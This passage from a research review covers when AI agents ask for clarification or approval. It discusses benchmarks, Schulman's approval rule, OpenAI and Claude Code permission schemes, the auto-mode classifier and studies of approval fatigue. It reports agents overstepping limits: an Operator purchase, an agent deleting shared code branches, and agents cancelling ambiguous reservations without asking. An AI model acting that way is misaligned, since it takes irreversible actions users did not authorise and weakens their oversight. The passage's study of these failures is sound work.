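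The researchers also ran three models on incomplete tasks in a simulated company, for 100 sessions each, and let them decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming about halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much. This is doubtful because every request was missing something, although agents could complete some of the tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 3% of sessions and Claude in 11%. The researchers tentatively attribute the difference to the quality of the questions, but they also describe GPT-5.2's questions as more specific. The tasks were also so hard that agents usually failed even with complete requests, so it is difficult to connect success with asking at all.

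### Prompts that separate two kinds of doubt

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tried to improve agents' decisions about when to ask by changing only the prompt. If an agent reports a single confidence score, a low score may mean that the task is hard or that the request is vague, and the agent should ask only if the request is vague. Matsnev's prompt has the agent report two numbers at every step, its confidence in its next action and a score u for how incomplete the request seems, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (missing critical details). The agent must ask if u is at least 0.5.

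He compared this with a prompt that asks for one confidence score, and with a version that also keeps past scores in the agent's history. One test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In half of the tasks, he removed the object or the place from the request, leaving requests such as "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the complete one.

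He scored the questions with F1, a standard measure that combines precision P (how often the task was vague, when the agent asked) with recall R (how often the agent asked, when the task was vague):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Averaged over five models, the new prompt had an F1 of 0.68 on the household tasks, which was 73% higher than the 0.39 with a single score and 36% higher than the version with a history. But 0.68 is barely better than always asking, which has a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.5, for an F1 of about 0.67. On a similar test with online shopping, the new prompt averaged only 0.46.

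Accuracy is more informative here because it also counts not asking as correct when the request is complete. An agent that always asked would score about 50%. The new prompt averaged 68% on the household tasks, so it helped agents distinguish vague requests from complete ones there. On the shopping tasks it averaged 49%, no better than chance.

The results also varied greatly between models. This table compares the single-score prompt with the new one on the household tasks:

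| Model | Asked about vague tasks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26% → 48% | 36% → 46% |
| GLM-4.7 | 5% → 61% | 65% → 69% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20% → 73% | 27% → 28% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 30% → 74% | 24% → 21% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 90% → 93% | 54% → 23% |

GLM-4.7 rarely asked before the new prompt, so it had a lot of room to improve. DeepSeek already asked about most vague tasks. With the new prompt, it also asked about nearly two-thirds of the complete ones, and its success rate fell by more than half.

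Across all five of Matsnev's benchmarks, average success fell from 28.6% with one score to 27.8% with a history and 27.0% with the new prompt. In failed runs, he found agents that reasoned at length about whether the request was complete but only briefly about the action itself, a problem he calls capability dilution. He doubts that better wording would fix it and recommends training models to judge their own uncertainty instead. As an example, he cites SAGE-Agent, an earlier system whose training raised a small model's clarification accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2%.

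### Training a model to ask

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, leave the agent alone and train a second, small model to ask on its behalf. After each of the agent's tool calls, this clarifier sees the result and decides whether to put a question to the user. Its training reward is a version of information gain. The true goal G, which the clarifier can't see when it chooses a question, is a text of L tokens (words or parts of words). If x is the conversation so far, Q the question and A the answer, the reward is

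(1/L) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

A question gets a higher reward the more its answer helps the model predict the true goal. For example, if the model gives each token of the goal a typical probability of 0.5 before the answer and 0.6 after it, the reward is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.18. Not asking gives a reward of 0. An answer that distracts the model can make the reward negative, which discourages needless questions.

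The researchers made the simulated user reveal information only when a question was specific and relevant. If it had revealed the goal in response to "Can you tell me more?", the clarifier would have learned to earn the reward by asking vague questions.

The researchers trained the clarifier on simulated customer service for a shop, then tested it with five agents on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. They report that average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, though the results for the individual agents average 27.0%. The clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task but added only 0.3 steps in total, because the agents needed fewer steps of their own. A larger model without the special training asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered success, to 23.0%.

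Most of the gain came from the airline tasks, where success rose by 5.4 percentage points. There were only 50 of these tasks, so that is fewer than three extra successes per agent. There was also little room for improvement. For one agent, even being given the complete request raised success only from 15.4% to 18%, so missing information did not cause most of its failures.

In a further experiment, the researchers raised the maximum number of questions, and success rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. Questions that look sensible evidently aren't always useful. When the researchers rewarded questions that another language model judged to be good, success on the airline tasks dropped to 8%, compared with 14.3% with no questions.

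The design has a serious gap for irreversible actions because the clarifier intervenes only after a tool call has returned. If the assistant's first call deletes the archive, the clarifier can't ask in time to prevent it.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use a related reward for question answering. They found that models that were only prompted either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. Their training rewards a question if the user's reply makes the correct answer more likely, and adds a separate bonus or penalty depending on whether the query was ambiguous. This trains how to ask and when to ask as two skills. The trained model outperformed the strongest outside method on three tests, although it was smaller.

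The results of *CLEAT* (2026), another training method, show why it helps to report needless questions separately. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, vague and complete. Other methods asked about vague instructions at similar rates but differed substantially in overall accuracy. Measuring only how often agents asked about vague instructions would have missed this difference.

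Training therefore looks more promising than prompting if each question carries a penalty. Deng and colleagues' training improved success with about one question per task, whereas Matsnev's prompt led to better-placed questions in some models but many needless ones in DeepSeek. The studies used different agents and tasks, though, so this isn't a direct comparison.

### Which models, and what the tests leave out

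| Study | Newest models tested | Who answers a question | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5 | Nobody in the main test | Choosing correctly between acting, asking and relaxing |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nobody | Acting in one version of a task and stopping in the other |
| Gulati and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash | A simulated user who supplies the missing text | Completing the task |
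| Matsnev | GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7 | The simulation, which reveals the complete request | Asking only about vague tasks, and completing the task |
| Deng and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 | A simulated user who knows the goal | Completing the task |

The newest models here, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5, were tested only on the puzzles. The tool-use results cover models from spring 2026 or earlier, so they can't show whether GPT-6 Astra would still cancel the flight first. Progress may not be steady, either. In *AgentAbstain*, newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than their predecessors, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at stopping.

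The biggest gap between these benchmarks and the newcomer's proposal is that the benchmarks don't test whether an agent learns anything lasting about what people value. They score each request separately, so an agent could score perfectly on all of them without carrying any answer over to the next task. If the manager explains on Monday that the legal department must see every contract before anyone deletes it, a good assistant should remember this on Tuesday and perhaps infer something about other legal records.

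The simulated users in the tests are also unrealistically helpful. They know what they want, answer at once, and want the same thing however the question is worded. None of them is like the manager who forgets about the legal department and says that nobody needs the archive. The researchers made most of the requests vague by deleting words from complete ones, so a definite right answer always existed. Matsnev recommends using requests that were ambiguous to begin with. These would include cases where the user hasn't yet decided and a question might create a preference instead of revealing one.

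## Approval rules for consequential actions and how people answer them

Unlike those simulated users, a real person may be busy or lack the knowledge to judge an AI's request for permission, and may say yes just to get back to work. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (December 2023), John Schulman presented a permission rule meant to prevent this.

### Approval from someone who understands

Under Schulman's rule, before taking any consequential action, an AI must get approval from a person who understands the reasons for the action, its downsides and its benefits. Pressing "Okay" isn't enough, so the AI might have to teach the person the background and then quiz them on it. In the archive case, the assistant might explain that the folder holds the only signed copies of some contracts, then ask the manager what the company would do if a customer disputed one.

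His examples of consequential actions were sufficiently large transactions and decisions that significantly affect someone, such as firing them. He thought developers could start immediately, because people already have reason to want an assistant to ask before it spends their money or gives their credentials to another site. Asking first also helps against phishing, where a fake message or website tricks someone into handing over credentials.

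Schulman described the idea as deeply flawed. He said companies would be under a lot of pressure to drop the rule because it slows work down. He considered over-regulation a more serious problem, because regulators, once involved, would feel pressure to stop AIs from doing things that should be allowed. He compared this to the New York subway, where he said trains still have conductors because their union lobbied for it.

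The quiz would make the rule even slower to apply. If each explanation and quiz took ten minutes, an agent that took 50 consequential actions a day would occupy one person for more than eight hours. The AI also writes both the explanation and the questions, so a manager could get full marks on a misleading account of what is in the archive.

### Deciding what counts as consequential

The rule is practical only if few actions count as consequential, and Schulman left the definition open. A spending limit is easy to check, but it would miss an action like deleting the archive, which involves no payment. Whether an action can be undone is a better guide. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface, and classified 0.8% as irreversible. An agent that asked only before irreversible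 calls would interrupt someone about once in 125 tool calls.

That figure is an estimate, because a Claude model classified each call in isolation. Irreversibility also differs from importance. A routine email to a customer is irreversible, but an agent could take a hospital's booking system offline for a day and the action could still be fully reversible.

Somebody also has to apply the test. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, whatever its abilities. In practice, users change the settings and the model decides when to stop, so Anthropic describes an agent's autonomy as the joint product of the developer, the user and the model.

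Schulman wanted the AI to enforce the rule on itself. To do so, the AI must recognise consequential actions and reliably keep to its limits. An AI that could only recognise them might know that an action needs approval and take it anyway.

### The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI has described the actions that need a user's approval in several ways. Futurism quoted its rule for Operator, an early agent that used a web browser for people, as requiring approval before "any significant action", such as submitting an order or sending an email. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced a successor that combined Operator with a research tool. According to Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, this agent needs confirmation before "consequential actions". OpenAI's help page calls them "high-impact actions" and adds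 that the user has to watch the agent work on certain websites. AARP, the US organisation for older people, quotes a promise to ask before "actions with real-world consequences, like making a purchase", and reports that OpenAI trained the agent to refuse bank transfers.

The examples in these rules are clearer than the definitions, but even a clear example doesn't guarantee compliance. AARP describes an early failure in which Operator "went rogue" and spent $31 on a dozen eggs.

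OpenAI's general guidance gives the agent more discretion. The October edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a document on how OpenAI's models should behave, tells them to control side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds. OpenAI later explained that an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its real-world effects. The agent therefore has to distinguish details it may fill in from those with serious consequences.

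Anthropic began with a rule that needed almost no judgement. By default, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), an outside survey of deployed agents, lists these among "higher-impact actions". OpenAI's help page uses nearly the same phrase for its own agent, but its examples are purchases and emails, a very different threshold from editing a single file.

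In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for individual and team plans to "auto mode", in which a classifier, an automated check based on a language model, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* groups the actions it should block into four categories:

- destroying data irreversibly or sending it outside the organisation
- weakening security or monitoring
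- relying on outside code or services that the user hasn't vouched for
- skipping review, or changing systems that other people share.

The classifier also has to determine whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). The agent started deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The classifier should block this because the request was vague and the deletion could not be undone.

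| Agent | What triggers a check | Who or what decides | Deleting the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Purchases, emails and other actions with real-world consequences | The user | The agent asks if it considers the deletion consequential |
| Claude Code, earlier default | Every file change and shell command | The user | The agent asks, as it does before trivial commands |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Actions that may be irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems | A classifier, and sometimes the user after a block | The classifier should block it unless the user clearly authorised it |

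When the user makes the decision, a click satisfies any of these rules. None of them requires, as Schulman does, that the person understand what they are approving.

### A trigger based on what the agent has established

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose a test that doesn't depend on anyone's sense of what is major. Every request relies on certain claims. "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty" relies on the folder being empty. The agent may act only if each such claim meets one of these conditions:

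- What the agent has observed shows that the claim is true.
- The agent raised the claim with the user, who settled it or explicitly authorised the action anyway.
- The agent tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

If the folder's record shows one item, the claim is false and the agent has to ask. This test gives the agent something definite to check, though it requires the same care with an empty drafts folder as with the company's contracts because it doesn't account for stakes.

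The researchers tested agents with 16 kinds of request, such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations matched the name. When the search results listed both, 36 older agents went ahead in 20% of runs on average. When the results showed one reservation and only stated that there were two, they went ahead in 54%. An added instruction limiting them to what the user's words authorised cut this to 9%, but also made them less willing to act when only one reservation matched.

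The newest models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, never went ahead in either situation. But when the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, they cancelled it in 93% to 100% of runs. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent can avoid this by reasoning better. If everything an agent can look up is the same whether there is one match or two, it will act without asking equally often in both cases. The search tool's design therefore partly determines when the agent asks.

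Making actions reversible didn't lead agents to disclose their doubts. The researchers gave 13 of the older agents a way to undo the action, and 12 of them went ahead in at least some runs despite the second match. Eleven of those 12 told the user about it in at most half the runs where they acted.

### How often agents stop and people step in

In Claude Code, most approval prompts come from the product's settings, but the model can also choose to stop and consult the user. Anthropic examined why Claude did so in 500,000 completed turns, where a turn is the work between one user message and the next. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that Claude may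 still stop at the wrong moments.

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they let it act without approval more often, but they also interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. It also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

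Anthropic found that Claude Code asked questions more often than people interrupted it, but independent data show the reverse. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 4.5%. These developers were early adopters and may not be typical, and the two studies may have counted stops differently, so neither result is conclusive.

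After about 46% of their prompts, users also corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported a failure. Users in these sessions therefore exercised most of their control after the agent had acted, which is too late to prevent an action that can't be undone.

### Approving out of habit

Claude Code users accept nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in its account of how it built auto mode, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. The company attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them.

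The approval rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. To find out whether people notice the harmful ones, someone has to plant a dangerous command and see who rejects it.

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more prompts.

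These testers had less to lose than a developer working on a real project, which probably made them less careful. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous prompt, so the people who saw it late may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also had a product to justify. Even so, the detection rate is so low that real users could catch several times as many dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

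A reviewer this inattentive adds almost nothing in the archive case. Suppose the manager approves every harmless deletion and 86.4% of harmful ones. The value of deferring is then

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.864 × 100 ≈ −9.3

This is worse than leaving the archive alone and not much better than the −12 for deleting it without asking. The manager's yes lowers the chance that somebody needs the files only from 20% to about 18%.

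There are signs of over-reliance outside permission prompts too. Baumann and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers with AI assistants were more likely to write insecure code and more confident that it was secure. In their own data, code changes written almost entirely by an agent introduced 0.47 potential security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code and 0.15 when they shared the work. This isn't a controlled comparison, since people may give agents different kinds of work. Users objected to the agent's work about as often in each case, so frequent objections evidently don't mean people are catching security flaws.

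### Learning the trigger from past approvals

One way to reduce fatigue is to ask less often when someone nearly always says yes. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that does this. In one test, a simulated user approved 95% of requests. The agent inferred that this user wanted fewer check-ins and stopped asking them to approve low-risk plans. It still had to ask about some changes, such as those to security-sensitive files, regardless of the user's record.

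Approvals given out of trust and out of fatigue look the same in the record, so a system that learns from them would respond the same way to a user who reads every prompt and agrees as to one who has stopped reading. Fewer prompts would save the careful user time and might restore some of the tired user's attention, but for the tired user they would also remove checks based on answers that carried little information. Fixed exceptions matter for this reason, though people still have to write them.

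### Replacing the person who approves

Anthropic gave its auto-mode classifier the same dangerous commands it had given paid testers, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed.

A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the rate of false alarms matters too. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified something the user had said as consent. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

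The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, versus 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the controlled study because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

Schulman's prediction about pressure to drop the rule has largely come true for Claude Code. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had set rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. At business customers that adopted auto mode, people who used it submitted about 25% more code changes. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend auto mode to most Claude apps.

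In February 2026, Anthropic argued against laws that would require a person to approve every action, saying they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its later study of the testers supports it.

However, the rule that Anthropic replaced was much cruder than Schulman's. It required approval for nearly every action, whether or not the user understood it, whereas Schulman wanted approval only for consequential actions, after an explanation. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its data hint that people pay more attention to a question with more context. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Some of those users presumably just preferred a different approach, so the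 39% figure doesn't show how many would have noticed a dangerous step.

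## The search terms and collections that lead to this work

Schulman's approval rule, the permission prompts in Claude Code and the assistance game all involve an AI that checks with people, but someone searching for one will rarely find the others. A newcomer who searches for a phrase like "an AI that asks humans what is desirable" will find even less, because few researchers describe their work that way.

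### Why the obvious words find little

Even "value alignment", the broadest term for the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, has no settled meaning. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviews 172 papers on the subject and finds that their definitions are diverse and often shallow, and that some papers give none. This makes it hard to tell which of the papers address the same problem.

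A search for "learning values" can find papers about what people care about and papers about value functions in reinforcement learning. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that a value function estimates the future reward an agent can expect from each state if it keeps following its current policy. McKinlay and colleagues had to discard papers that used "value" only in a technical sense. They also excluded papers containing words such as "genome" and "protein sequence", presumably because "alignment" has a separate meaning in biology.

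The person who answers has even more names. In a thesis on robot learning, Callaghan (2024) uses "teacher" for someone who might demonstrate a movement, choose between several, correct one, or mark one as good or bad. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* uses "advisor", as does Kosoy's work. Cohen and Hutter use "mentor", Christiano uses "overseer", and language-model researchers use "user". These terms are worth adding to a search because "human" appears in too many abstracts to narrow the results much.

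Some differences in wording reflect a difference in aim. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, distinguishes "active learning", in which a system asks for information to improve its model for future inputs, from "interactive learning", in which it asks a user follow-up questions only to deal with the current request. The newcomer wants the AI to revise its beliefs about what is desirable, which is closer to active learning, although "interactive" sounds more natural.

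The vocabulary also changes over time. Ten years before the clarification benchmarks of 2026, Miller, Chopra and colleagues trained a bot to choose when to ask its teacher a question (*Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, 2016). They called the bot a "dialogue agent" and a "student", so a search for "LLM agents" would probably miss their paper.

### One phrase searched by wording and by meaning

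"Interactive value learning" doesn't appear to be an established term in any of these fields, though a newcomer might reasonably guess that the idea has that name. Seven searches across the web, PubMed, Wikipedia and arXiv (a server where researchers post papers) returned no excerpt with the exact phrase. Somebody may still have used it, since an excerpt shows only part of a document, but an established term would normally turn up.

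The same query also shows how the two main kinds of search differ. Keyword search looks for documents that contain the words in the query. Semantic search looks for documents with a similar meaning. A language model converts each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the query in the same way, and the search engine compares the two lists, a and b. A common measure is cosine similarity:

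similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two lists, so only their direction matters. A score of 1 means the two lists point the same way.

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, used embeddings of 768 numbers. Two invented numbers are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the query is (0.8, 0.6), a paper on asking people questions is (0.6, 0.8), and a paper on value functions is (0.96, −0.28). Each list has length 1, so the scores are:

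- asking people questions: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- value functions: 0.8 × 0.96 − 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.60

The paper on asking questions ranks higher even if it doesn't share a single word with the query.

A search for the exact phrase "interactive value learning" found nothing. The first result on arXiv, *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), matches the individual words but is about systems that imitate an expert. There, "value" means the expert's value function, though the conclusion also includes the phrase "the value of interaction", which uses the word in a third sense.

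A web search, which evidently didn't require an exact match, ranked Yuan et al. (2022) first. They study robots that work with people, and they use the term "bidirectional value alignment" for a process in which the robot infers what people value and explains its own behaviour to them. This is much closer to what the newcomer meant, although the phrase is different. The two searches covered different collections, so we can't conclude that one method is generally better.

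Semantic search ranks whatever is in the collection, so it returns a top result even when nothing relevant exists. The ranking also depends on which text the developers embedded. Kirchner and colleagues used titles and abstracts, or the first two to five paragraphs of a forum post. Their rankings therefore don't reflect ideas that appear only halfway through a paper or in a comment, like the one where Shah describes an agent that gives someone heroin without asking.

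Keyword search is easier to check, because a researcher can publish the exact query. McKinlay and colleagues published theirs. Their main search of Scopus, a database of academic publications, required a phrase such as "value alignment", "alignment problem" or "human preference", together with a word such as "agent" or "autonomous". It returned 535 papers, and they kept 90.

None of McKinlay and colleagues' queries contained a word for asking, clarifying or deferring. The abstract by Miller and colleagues contains "asking questions" but none of the required alignment phrases, so this search would miss it. McKinlay and colleagues found 44 of their 172 papers, about a quarter, by following the bibliographies of papers they already had. They limited the search to finished publications in English, which leaves out preprints and forum posts. They ran the main search in November 2023, more than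 two years before the review appeared.

### Established terms that sound similar

Several real terms resemble "interactive value learning":

- *Interactive value iteration.* Value iteration is a standard way to compute a good policy by repeatedly updating a value function. Weng and Zanuttini, in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (2013), adapt it to problems where the system knows the order of the rewards but not their sizes. It asks a tutor to compare sequences of rewards while it works out the policy. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* improves the method by delaying each question as long as possible, since some turn out to be unnecessary.
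- *Interactive reinforcement learning.* A person gives feedback while an agent learns a task, often to speed up the learning. *Toward an Interactive Reinforcement Based Learning Framework* shortens this to IRL, which more often stands for inverse reinforcement learning.
- *Interactive machine learning.* This is broader, and covers algorithms and interfaces that let people help to train a model. *Human–Machine Collaborative Learning for Streaming Data-Driven Scenarios* includes examples such as teaching new concepts to a search engine.
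- *Value learning.* This is an established term on LessWrong, where writers distinguish "ambitious" value learning, which aims at a full account of what people want, from the "narrow" kind, which covers particular tasks and goals.

Interactive value iteration is the closest term in wording and is also fairly close in substance, although "value" has its technical meaning. In alignment writing, the closest phrase is "through interactive learning", used as a description rather than the name of a field. It appears in an article by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, about research by Owain Evans and Andreas Stuhlmüller on how people's biases make it difficult for AIs to learn their preferences this way.

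### Terms for each part of the proposal

Newcomers will usually do better searching for one part of the proposal at a time. The table gives a term from each field and a work that uses it or a close variant. Among these works, *Alignment between human and agent* (2025) treats learning a user's preferences as "query selection" and rates questions by their "expected value of information". Rosenthal and Veloso presented another, *Monte Carlo preference elicitation for learning additive reward functions* (2012), at a robotics workshop, and McKinlay and colleagues list it in their bibliography.

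| Part of the proposal | Alignment forums and essays | Reinforcement learning and learning theory | Robotics and human–computer interaction | Language-model research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger: when to ask | "humans in the loop": Schulman | "asking for help": Plaut and colleagues | "active reward learning": *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* | "clarification": Matsnev |
| Question: what to ask | "querying the user": Arbital | "elicitation": Weng and Zanuttini | "preference elicitation": Rosenthal and Veloso | "query selection": *Alignment between human and agent* |
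| Answer: who gives it | "overseer": Christiano | "mentor": Cohen and Hutter | "teacher": Callaghan | "simulated user": Deng and colleagues |
| Update: what the AI learns | "value learning": the LessWrong page *Value Learning* | "inverse reward design": Mindermann and colleagues | "preference-based reward learning": Ellis and colleagues | "interactive learning": *Position* |
| Choice: act, wait or leave it to the person | "deference": Astral Codex Ten | "deferral": Garber and colleagues; "corrigibility": Nayebi | "levels of autonomy": the Knight First Amendment Institute | "abstention": Liu and colleagues |
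| Objective: why the AI asks at all | "approval-directed": Christiano | "assistance game": Laidlaw and colleagues | "value alignment": Yuan et al. | "reward modeling": Leike and colleagues |

The columns are a rough guide, because terms spread from one field to another. "Corrigibility" was common on the alignment forums before Nayebi used it in a theorem. Ellis and colleagues tested their method on writing as well as robots.

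Several of these terms need a second word to be useful. Searching for "mentor" alone mostly returns advice on careers and teaching, so it works better with "reinforcement learning" or "irreversible". In machine learning, "deferral" often means that a classifier hands a difficult case, such as an X-ray, to a human expert. That work is relevant to when an AI should ask, but usually not to how it learns what people want. Searching for "corrigibility" returns more work on shutting an AI down than on having it check with a person first.

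### Forum tags

The Alignment Forum is a curated site for alignment research, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. Both sites have tag pages that collect posts on one topic. The *Value Learning* tag is one of the closest to the newcomer's proposal and lists more than a hundred posts.

The page's introduction traces the idea of an AI that is uncertain about its utility function to Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). It also links to broad literature reviews from 2018 and 2019, when work on assistance games was still fairly new.

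As of June 2026, the newest post under the tag was from March, but nobody had edited the introduction since December 2024. The introduction includes the opinion that value learning becomes feasible only when an AI can do scientific research, and one contributor argues the same in posts on the list. But robotics researchers have for years used far simpler systems to learn people's preferences.

Post titles on the forum don't always indicate the subject. "Cake, or death!" is a 2012 post by Armstrong about an agent that doesn't know whether it should value cake or death. A keyword search of titles for "asking" or "uncertainty" would miss it, but someone browsing the tag might open it.

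Searching only the forums would miss much of the subject. Kirchner and colleagues used embeddings to sort alignment research into five clusters, and work on human-queried objectives seems to fall into at least two of them. Armstrong, Byrnes, Christiano and Shah are among the five most frequent authors in the "value alignment" cluster, which includes learning human preferences. Its theoretical work tends to appear on the Alignment Forum. Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, who helped develop the assistance game, are among the top five in the "agent alignment" cluster, whose work tends to appear on arXiv.

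### The Shallow Review of 2025

Newcomers can find a recent overview of the whole field in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). It organises about 800 links into research agendas, with critiques and the names of people working on many of them. The authors call it shallow because they aren't specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry.

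*Methodology* describes how the team chose its papers. They collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, along with all papers by about 120 safety researchers. They added posts from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, several people's lists of links, and some conference pages, for a total of more than 3,000 candidates. A language model filtered and sorted them, but it made systematic omissions, so the team went through the remaining links by hand.

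These rules favour papers framed as safety research. The abstract of *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* is about robots adapting to human preferences and contains none of the three search terms. A similar paper from 2025 would have been found only if its authors were among the 120 researchers or somebody had linked to it.

A paper can also be in the review under an unexpected heading. MONA, Google DeepMind's approval-based training method, is listed under "Black-box make-AI-solve-it", next to work on AI debate, so a reader who looked only for a heading about approval would miss it.

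The review is still a useful reference, and its data are public, but it covers only papers from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. It therefore omits *AgentAbstain* and the other 2026 clarification studies, as well as nearly all the founding papers on assistance games. The authors warn that a paper's absence "is not strong negative evidence" about its relevance.

### The Alignment Research Dataset and its chatbot

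In 2022, to cover informal writing as well as papers, Kirchner and colleagues gathered 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, 707 arXiv papers, more than 1,300 articles from blogs and personal websites, and hundreds of wiki entries and transcripts. They released the collection, which became known as the Alignment Research Dataset, with the code that built it.

The study's first results misleadingly showed alignment papers on arXiv becoming rarer after 2019. One author explained why in the comments on the forum version, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*: many of the reading lists they had started from dated from 2020 or earlier. A newcomer who relies on an old list could also wrongly conclude that researchers had abandoned an idea.

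To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from other papers that alignment researchers cite. Its AUC was 0.75, which means it would score a random alignment paper above a random paper of the other kind about 75% of the time. They applied it to arXiv's AI section and added 4,621 papers, after which the apparent decline disappeared. At this accuracy, some of the added papers are probably irrelevant and some relevant ones are probably still missing.

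Volunteers later updated the dataset for a chatbot at AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI safety. The chatbot retrieves the passages closest in meaning to the user's question, and a language model writes an answer that cites them. Its developers announced it in December 2023 as an early prototype and warned that it could make mistakes despite the citations.

Neither seems dependable for recent work. In 2026 a developer working on the dataset said the copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, was out of date and recommended using the code instead, though the code still didn't collect comments. Under the chatbot's announcement, a reader asked whether other projects had replaced it. A quick way to test whether the chatbot is current is to ask it about a recent paper, such as *AgentAbstain*, and check whether the link it gives leads to that paper.

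### Newer collections built with language models

In 2026 a LessWrong user had Claude read and summarise nearly 4,000 AI safety papers published since 2020. Claude first found about 350 papers through its own searches and existing lists. The user then collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those, and Claude read the ones it was confident were about AI safety. Readers can search the results by topic, technique or dataset.

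The cut-off date excludes the original work on approval-directed agents, the assistance game and the off switch, so the database is better for finding later work than for finding who had an idea first. It also favours papers close to the original 350 and has few forum posts, though the user was working on adding more.

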